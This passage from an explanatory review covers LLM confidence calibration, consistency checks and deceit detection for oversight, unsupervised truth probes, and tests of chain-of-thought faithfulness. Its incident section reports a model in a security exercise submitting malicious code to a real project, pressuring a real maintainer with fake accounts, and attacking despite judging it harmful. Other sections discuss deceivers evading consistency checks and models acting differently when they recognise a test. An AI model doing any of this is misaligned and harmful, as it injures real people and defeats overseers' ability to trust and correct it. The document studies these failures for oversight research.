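Zhao and colleagues also compared the confidence circuit with the circuit that retrieves the answer. The lists of each circuit's ten most important components had a shared-to-total ratio of 0.18, which means they shared three components. Random lists of ten from Qwen's 612 attention heads and MLP layers would rarely share even one. This again suggests partial separation, this time based on a comparison of components.

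To reduce overconfidence, the researchers subtracted an overconfidence direction from the outputs of the top ten components while the model wrote its rating. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on all questions, using the subtraction strength that worked best on those same questions.

| Questions | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (open-ended) | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.570 | 0.020 |
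| NQOpen (open-ended) | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.074 |

These improvements are large, but they concern the scale of the ratings. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so the ratings may be lower without being better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, which fits a simple conversion formula to ratings of answers already marked right or wrong, reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008 without changing the network. Zhao and colleagues present their intervention mainly as evidence that they found the right components, not as the best way to calibrate a model.

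### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

Answering a question instead of declining also expresses confidence. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. When they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversation formatting, it continued with "Pickleball".

The trace of the refusal showed a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress these features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question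 about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical".

This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, although more weakly. Strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. The model declined without any suppression when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, and the "known answer" features were inactive.

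Recognising a name is thus partly separate from retrieving a fact about the person, so a model can answer because it recognises the name even when it can't retrieve the fact. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Still, the account suggests that asking for obscure facts about famous people is a good test for overconfidence.

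Token probabilities can also fail to reveal invented facts. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) prompted Phi-2, a small model, about the heights of the real Mount Cook and the nonexistent Mount Silverhorn. The model predicted a specific height for each. Its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was almost the same in both cases (2.14 and 2.36), so it gave little sign that one mountain didn't exist.

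Not all models are uncertain by default. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found nearly the reverse in Qwen3-4B. They gave it short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the pencil must be in the third, but if it rules out only one, the model should say that the pencil might be in either of the other two.

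In the uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it completed a sentence in words, 27 percent when it could answer "I don't know", and 80 percent when it gave a score from 1 to 5. Boosting 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 errors in the sentences and 30 of the 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only 1 of the 241 errors in the scores. Where the model's sentences were correctly uncertain, suppressing those features removed nearly all the uncertainty. Suppressing 20 certainty features in the certain stories changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues infer that the model expresses certainty unless a small group of features overrides it.

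The result for numerical scores needs some caution because the prompt asked how confident the model was "about the answer" without having it give one, and any score below 5 counted as uncertain. Even so, the same model can look cautious or reckless depending on how a tester asks about its confidence.

### Self-evaluation, distortion or both

The studies of Gemma and the two smaller models seem to disagree about whether verbal confidence is a real evaluation. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a later paper, complicates the favourable account of Gemma. In its experiment, models answered a question and rated their answer, then decided in a separate step whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know".

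Across four models that answered without reasoning first, verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for numerical ratings, but only 0.018 for token probabilities. Token probabilities also predicted correctness better than either kind of rating did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

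A model's confidence rating could predict well whether it withholds an answer even if the rating reflected only evidence about correctness, because the model might withhold any answer rated below some threshold. To test whether ratings reflect anything else, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. In Gemma 4 31B, steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer. Kumaran concludes that a rating mostly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

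In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) inserted answers into the replies of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had the models rate their confidence in them. The models gave the correct answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer. On questions that a model had answered wrongly, it rated its own wrong answer about as highly as the correct one.

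The evidence best supports the view that a model's confidence ratings reflect a real but distorted evaluation of its answer. The ratings usually carry some information about correctness and depend on activations that form after the answer. But the evaluation favours the answer the model has already given, and many models give ratings that are too high. Rescaling the ratings can correct the inflation, but it can't remove the model's preference for its own answers.

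The mechanistic findings may also describe different stages of how a model rates its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that an evaluation forms at the line break, while Zhao and colleagues looked for components that act at the last position, where the model writes its rating. Late components could inflate an evaluation that was informative when it formed. If so, suppressing them should lower the ratings without reducing their AUROC, which would be easy to measure. The studies also used models of very different sizes, and a 27-billion-parameter model may evaluate its answers better than one with 3 billion.

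### Comparing the three measures

To find out which measure works best for a particular model and task, a tester needs some questions with known answers:

1. Choose questions that resemble the ones the model will face in use.
2. Have the model answer each question once, and record the token probability in the prompt that produced the answer.
3. Ask for a rating of that answer, with the same wording and scale every time.
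4. Ask each question about 20 more times in fresh conversations, and count the answers that mean the same as the original.
5. Calculate the ECE and AUROC of each measure on the same answers. Then repeat the calculation on random resamples of the questions to see whether the differences could be due to chance.

The prompt matters greatly in step 2. Kim and Kang measured each answer's token probability after different prompts, keeping the answer and its verbal rating fixed. With the prompt that had produced the answer, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.702 for verbal confidence. With only the bare question, token probability's AUROC fell to 0.568. Which measure was better clearly changed in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average token score also fell from 0.732 to 0.149, so a threshold chosen with one prompt can be useless with another.

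The results may not carry over to other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that verbal confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in English. In African languages, verbal confidence was less well calibrated than token probability, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 against 0.429.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that after one type of follow-up message, the likelihood of a model's answer tended to rise while its stated confidence did not. This pattern held in all 24 sets of results.

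Without an answer key, sample agreement can still show that ratings are too high. Suppose each question has one right answer, and let $\pi$ be the share of runs that give the most common answer. The right answer can't be more common than that, so over many questions

$$\text{average accuracy} \le \text{average } \pi$$

If a model rates its sampled answers at 95 percent on average, but the average $\pi$ is only 60 percent, the ratings are too high by at least 35 points. This comparison is informative only if training hasn't taught the model to match its ratings to sample agreement. The limit also applies only to sampled answers, because an answer at temperature 0 is often the most common one and can be right more often than a typical sample.

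If a model makes the same mistake in every run, $\pi$ is 100 percent and the limit rules out nothing.

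## Using agreement and contradiction as evidence in oversight

An overseer is a person or system that checks a model's work and can act on the result. Overseers often can't grade an answer, because the outcome lies in the future, because experts disagree or because the model is better at the task than they are. They may still know a rule that several of its answers must obey. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general method on this idea. The tester chooses inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that stand in a known relation $P$. That relation guarantees a relation $Q$ between the true answers $y_1, y_2, \dots$, even if nobody knows them:

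$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(y_1, y_2, \dots)$$

If the model's answers break $Q$, at least one of them is wrong, but the rule doesn't show which. For example, to be consistent, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage.

The researchers tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning, then 0 percent after Black played the move Leela had recommended.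 Even a novice can see that one of those estimates must be badly wrong.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the failures only three- to sevenfold. An algorithm that looked for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence about the worst cases.

Fluri and colleagues found similar faults in language models. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. People who disagree about whether a suspect deserves bail can still agree that this is a mistake.

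### Consistency as a stand-in for accuracy

If consistency predicted accuracy, an overseer could rank forecasting models without waiting for the events. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten rules. They scored each mismatch by the profit a bettor could guarantee by treating the model's probabilities as prices. If a model gives probability $p$ to an event and $n$ to its negation, the score is

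$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-n)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,n}\right)$$

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation score about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for a failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.057 because small changes matter more near 0 and 1. By this standard, the early reasoning model o1-mini broke the negation rule in more than half of cases.

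The researchers then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
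|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability rule did best. One likely reason is that an uninformative forecaster can't pass it easily. A model that answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails this one because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

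Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. Error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Inconsistency across all ten rules correlated only slightly more strongly on this measure, but a second measure of inconsistency gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

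Current models pass many of the simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked for probabilities in separate conversations. One question might be whether a claim is true when the only evidence is a report from a source with a known track record. The model estimated the probability of the claim, $P(X)$, directly. It also estimated the probability of each possible state $z$ of the source (careful or careless) and the probability of the claim given each state. These answers must satisfy

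$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

The two sides differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The differences were larger for the other five models, especially when the records described probabilities in words or a claim had several parts.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average mismatch, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's persisted. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's mismatch more than Gemini's.

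Within every model, larger mismatches went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This partly follows from arithmetic, because when two estimates are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. An overseer can use the size of a mismatch to decide which answers to examine first, but not to decide which estimate to trust. When Gemini's two estimates differed greatly, the one built from parts was closer to the truth in 64 percent of cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct estimate was better on average.

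Consistency can also rise without a gain in accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports that a language model with no special training, when asked to reconcile a set of forecasts, removed every measured violation but made the Brier score 4 percent worse. The rules also do not all measure one general ability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast reduced its average violation of the "and" rule by 75 percent but increased its average violation of the negation rule by 46 percent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones on two kinds of inference, in all three model families it tested. An overseer who relies on a single rule could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

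### What agreement is worth

Suppose a model answers two linked yes/no questions, each with 90 percent accuracy. If the errors are independent, both answers are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. The answers therefore agree in 82 percent of cases, and 0.81/0.82 = 98.8 percent of those agreeing pairs are right. If the errors are fully shared, the answers always agree and are right 90 percent of the time, so the overseer learns nothing from the check.

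More generally, let $p$ be the accuracy of each answer and $d$ the contradiction rate. Each answer is wrong alone in half of the contradictions, so both are right with probability $p - d/2$. The chance that agreeing answers are right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p - d/2}{1 - d}$$

The table applies this to answers that are each 90 percent accurate. The middle row is halfway between independent and fully shared errors.

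| Errors | Contradiction rate | Share of one answer's errors that the check exposes | Accuracy when the answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Partly shared | 9% | 45% | 94.0% |
| Fully shared | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

Separate mechanisms tend to cause more contradictions, which someone has to resolve, but they also make agreement more informative. A model that uses one mechanism for both answers may look more reliable because it never contradicts itself, yet a consistency check would expose none of its errors.

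A high contradiction rate is a good sign only if accuracy stays the same. If each answer were 70 percent accurate and the errors were independent, the contradiction rate would rise to 42 percent, but agreeing answers would be right only 84 percent of the time. An overseer can estimate the accuracy $p$ from questions with known answers and the contradiction rate $d$ from questions that nobody can grade. The estimate of $p$ is less reliable, because accuracy on the gradable questions may not carry over to harder ones.

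Separate mechanisms don't guarantee independent errors. Two circuits can both fail on a hard problem, or learn the same misconception from the same text. An overseer who assumes that two circuits err independently because they share few components will probably trust their agreement too much.

Agreement is also stronger evidence for dates than for yes/no answers, because two wrong dates usually differ while two wrong yes/no answers always match. Suppose each answer is 90 percent accurate and errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong dates. Both answers then give the same wrong date in only 0.1 percent of cases, and answers that agree are correct about 99.9 percent of the time.

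When two answers contradict each other, the overseer should favour the kind of answer that is usually more accurate. Suppose the first kind is right 90 percent of the time and the second 70 percent, with independent errors. Only the first answer is right in 27 percent of cases, and only the second in 7 percent. The first is therefore right in 27 of every 34 contradictions, or 79 percent.

### Reading a contradiction as deceit

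An overseer may see a contradiction as a lie that the model failed to maintain. A lie here is an answer that the model represents as false and gives in order to mislead someone. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could expose lies, on the assumption that consistent answers are easier to give when they are true, but they did not test that assumption.

Even if it holds, one contradiction is weak evidence. Suppose 1 percent of models deceive, and that deceivers contradict themselves in 40 percent of cases and honest models in 18 percent, the rate for independent errors in the table above. Of 10,000 models given one check, 100 are deceivers, of which 40 contradict themselves. The other 9,900 are honest, and 1,782 of them contradict themselves. The chance that a model with a contradiction is a deceiver is therefore

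$$\frac{40}{40 + 1{,}782} \approx 2.2\%$$

The contradiction roughly doubles the probability of deceit, but if an overseer accused models on this basis, about 98 of every 100 accused would be honest.

Repeating the check helps more slowly than one might expect. If a model contradicts itself in 8 of 20 independent checks, the typical rate for a deceptive model, the probability that it is deceptive rises only to 12 percent. With 16 contradictions in 40 checks, that probability reaches 66 percent.

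Those figures assume that every honest model has the same contradiction rate, which is unrealistic. If 5 percent of honest models also contradict themselves in 40 percent of cases, perhaps because separate mechanisms produce their answers, there are 495 such models for every 100 deceivers. No number of checks could then raise the probability of deceit above 100/595, or 17 percent, because these honest models and the deceivers contradict themselves equally often.

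A skilled deceiver might also avoid contradicting itself. If deceivers contradicted themselves in only 5 percent of cases, a contradiction would lower the probability of deceit to 0.3 percent. An overseer who looked for contradictions would then mostly flag honest models, whose answers may disagree because separate mechanisms computed them, not because the models are hiding an opinion.

To tell the causes apart, the overseer needs to change something that would affect deceit but not an honest fault. The table shows the expected results for four pure cases.

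| Test | Random variation | Separate mechanisms | Readout failure | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat both questions | Contradiction comes and goes | Persists | Persists | Usually persists |
| Remove any benefit from misleading the user | No change | No change | No change | Becomes rarer |
| Reverse which answer would benefit the model's task | No change | Errors keep their direction | Errors keep their direction | Errors change direction |
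| Probe for the right value when the output is wrong | No clear pattern | Present or absent | Present | Present |

Reversing who benefits from an error is especially useful because it separates deceit from a fixed bias. Agarwal and colleagues found late layers that push towards a minus sign, and these would do so regardless of who gained. But a model can drift towards whatever answer helps it finish a task without representing that answer as false, so errors that change with the benefit don't prove deceit.

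A probe for the correct value can't distinguish deceit from a readout failure, since the value is present in both cases. To show deceit, the overseer would also need evidence that the model uses that value to choose a misleading answer. If it does, removing the value should change the answer, or at least how well the answer misleads.

### Searching activations for consistent truth values

An overseer who suspects deceit would like to read what the model represents as true without relying on its answers. Ordinary probes need correct labels for training, which the overseer may not have. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to replace the labels with a consistency rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

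1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both, and subtract the average of all "Yes" texts from the first and of all "No" texts from the second. This removes much of the difference between the words themselves.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each set of activations into a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text.
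4. Choose the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions.

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. Without the second term, the probe could assign 0.5 to everything and have no loss. The second term penalises that solution and pushes one probability towards 0.

The probe averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across ten datasets and five models. The models' own outputs, adjusted to remove a bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7 percent. The loss separates the questions into two groups but doesn't show which group is "true", so the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

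They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that the right answers remained in the activations when the output got worse. But the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA. Imitating wrong answers in a prompt is also very different from deceiving.

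Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the consistency rule can't identify truth by itself. Take any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

The two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The property could equally be whether the right answer to the question is "Yes" or whether the question contains the word "banana".

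This proof shows that such a probe is possible, but not that training will find it. To test whether training does, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were meant to learn whether each review was positive, but their accuracy on that question fell to chance, and many learned to identify the added word perfectly. The outcome depended on the probes' random initial weights.

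In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. This may be a slightly unfair test of the method, because the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A model completing the text should predict that the next speaker will agree with Alice, so the probes could have been detecting the answer the model was about to give. Even so, an overseer needs a method that can distinguish the answer a model is about to give from the true one.

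Without the added words or opinions, the probes classified the reviews well. The objection is therefore that the method finds the most prominent yes/no feature, which is sometimes truth. A simpler technique that uses the direction of greatest variation instead of the consistency rule gave similar results, suggesting that the rule contributes little.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later response, accepts much of this diagnosis. It notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. It proposes grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This should remove a distracting feature such as "Banana" or "Shed" if the clusters follow that feature. However, the paper gives no reason why the most prominent remaining feature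 must be truth.

Adding more consistency rules would exclude some false candidates. For example, "A and B" should be true only when both A and B are, and a random word at the end of a prompt won't follow that pattern. But the opinions of a consistent character would satisfy every such rule. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to also have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. To identify truth, the overseer needs other evidence, such as questions with known answers that the character gets wrong.

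### Judging an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model's judgement of an action can also conflict with what it does. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reports no real-world harm.

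The full technical report, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, compares judgement and conduct directly. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. From the same summary, they did one of two things:

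- They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to its actions and no internet access.
- They asked it directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack.

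These results show that an overseer can't rely on a model's answer about an action to predict whether it will take that action. They don't establish that separate mechanisms produce the judgement and the action. The two are not linked outputs in the strict sense, because a model can judge an action harmful and take it anyway without logical contradiction. A single mechanism could therefore produce a correct judgement that has too little influence on what the model does next.

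The model may also make the judgement only when someone asks. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. If a direct question triggers an assessment that the task doesn't, the same mechanism could work properly when the model is questioned but not run during the task.

The context also changes during a task. In the 25 runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn. As the task went on, it answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. Its judgement therefore moved closer to how it was acting, which would be surprising if the two were unrelated.

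The size of the gap also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

An explicit instruction had more effect than the evidence about harm. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs instead of in every run. Information in the summary could therefore change what the model did, so the model was probably not ignoring the summary when it acted. It may have treated the facts about the maintainer as less relevant to its next step than a direct command.

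Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They did not test this or examine the model's activations. They also argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it tended to reach conclusions that would let it finish the task.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 used these invalid arguments more than any other model tested. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but if the mistakes were random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

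But the maintainer was real, so arguments that the maintainer was simulated were more likely to be invalid. A fairer test would include simulated targets and tasks that the model can complete only if the target is real. If the model's invalid arguments then favored whichever conclusion let it complete the task, motivated reasoning would be a much stronger explanation.

Testing for separate mechanisms requires access to the model's internals. A researcher could take the activations behind the answer "this would harm a real person" and patch them into a run where the model is about to attack. If the attack stops, the model can use that judgement to guide its actions but did not do so in the original run. If nothing changes, the patch may have missed the relevant components, so the researcher would also need to look for a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes the judgement but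 not the conduct and another changes the conduct but not the judgement.

The models that attack less need the same scrutiny. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, while Opus 5.5 never did. But Opus 5.5 and other recent Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Their conduct may agree with their judgement because they recognise the test, and the two might not agree when they don't recognise it.

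## Testing whether written reasoning produced the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can reach the answer by two routes:

- On the direct route (question → answer), the model works out the answer from the question and makes no use of the written steps.
- On the written route (question → written steps → answer), the model reads results that it wrote down along the way and builds the answer from them.

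*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about an imaginary population in which 30 percent of people own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. To find the share of the population with at least four, the model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, writes down 7.2 percent and chooses that answer. The model can use the written product when generating every later token, so its answer can depend on the written reasoning. But it can also still use the question. If it can work out 7.2 percent from the question alone, it may give that answer regardless of the written steps. The answer can also depend on both the question and the written steps.

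A tester can find out how much an answer depends on the written steps by changing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. Most of these tests require the model to continue from edited reasoning, which a hosted service may not allow.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The truncation test has four steps:

1. Let the model reason and answer as usual.
2. Keep only the first sentence of the reasoning, and make the model answer at once.
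3. Repeat with two sentences, three and so on, and once with no reasoning at all.
4. Count how often each early answer matches the final one.

Early answers that already match the final one suggest the model bypassed the later steps. Lanham and colleagues ran this test on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They summarised the results for each set by the "area over the curve", which is roughly the average share of early answers that differ from the final one. A value of 0 means cutting the reasoning short never changed the answer. The table shows five of the sets, along with results for inserted mistakes.

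| Questions | Area over the curve, reasoning cut short | Area over the curve, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

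The model hardly used its reasoning on the easy science questions, which it could answer without any. On LogiQA, the reasoning steps changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about one point, so a model can rely on its reasoning without benefiting much from it.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues applied the same procedure to models trained to reason at length in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). On average across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's early answer changed during the reasoning for only 32 percent of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

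These averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Not counting brief flips, the answer changed for 76.5 percent of problems with a numerical answer, 33.0 percent of multiple-choice questions and 1.2 percent of tasks that asked the model to pick a software tool. Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points on the numerical problems and 15 on the multiple-choice questions. The model therefore usually decides early when it picks a tool, but not when it does mathematics.

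Datta and colleagues also found early decisions on harder questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, 67 percent of the reasoning came after the last change of answer that lasted. Only 5.2 percent of the final answers were right, so the model had mostly settled early on wrong answers. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, 33 percent of the reasoning came after the last such change.

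An early answer can match the final one even when the model doesn't bypass its written reasoning. The model may use the later steps to check its answer, keeping it if it finds no error and changing it if it does. On a question with four options, a random guess also matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced early answers with probes in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The probes could decode the final answer from the activations long before a monitor could tell it from the text, especially on MMLU questions that mainly test recall. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the researchers found what they call genuine reasoning. Backtracking and sudden insights appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted sharply, so these passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

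A probe may read an answer that the model doesn't yet use, but an early-stopping result partly addresses this concern. When the researchers stopped the reasoning on the probe's signal, the model used up to 80 percent fewer tokens on MMLU and 30 percent fewer on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

### Inserting a mistake

Truncation removes information, while this test supplies false information:

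1. Replace one step with a plausible but wrong version.
2. Delete everything after it, and let the model continue from there.
3. Compare the new answer with the original.
4. As a control, cut the reasoning at the same place without adding a mistake, and see how often the answer changes anyway.

When Lanham and colleagues changed 24 percent to 20 percent in the model's written reasoning on the television problem, the model then calculated 6 percent. That was not one of the options, and the model chose 4.67 percent instead of 7.2 percent. In this case, the answer depended on the written step.

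If a mistake in the written reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, this suggests that the model bypassed that reasoning, but it may instead have corrected the mistake without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without comment.

Suppose a tester inserts a mistake in each of 100 reasoning traces, and the final answer stays the same in 70. In 25 of those 70, the text generated after the mistake might openly correct it. The model must have processed the wrong step to correct it, so it did not bypass the written reasoning in these cases. In the other 45, the model continues with the right value without mentioning the mistake. It may have computed the answer without using the written steps, or it may have silently redone the calculation during the steps that followed.

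Asking those 45 questions again with no reasoning allowed helps separate the two. If the model then gets only 10 right, the direct route is unlikely to explain most of the 45. The 30 changed answers also need a control. If 5 of 100 answers change in the control, the mistakes probably caused only about 25 of the changes.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found proportions close to these. They inserted mistakes into reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B to the right answer and collected 21,238 continuations. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 27.8 percent of them. A judge model classified 26.9 percent as open corrections and 45.3 percent as silent bypass.

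The division between the last two groups is very uncertain. When Jia and Mu gave the judge four sets of instructions, the share of unchanged answers that it classified as bypass ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent. But two human annotators agreed on whether the mistake had spread to the answer in all 500 cases they read. A tester should treat the share of changed answers as the main result.

That share rose with the difficulty of the task, from 3.9 percent on GSM8K (school mathematics) to 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of mistake mattered much less. For example, changing a number or an operator led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K but 64.5 percent on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard.

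Jia and Mu attribute the low rate on school mathematics to shortcuts that bypass the written steps. That conclusion may be too strong, because the model still has the question's numbers in its context and can redo the faulty step as it continues writing.

An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret in reasoning models. The third model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, consistently let fewer mistakes through, which Jia and Mu attribute to its training in reasoning. A model that has learned to check its written reasoning may ignore an inserted mistake because it has detected the error.

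### Adding a hint

The hint test looks for an influence that the written reasoning leaves out:
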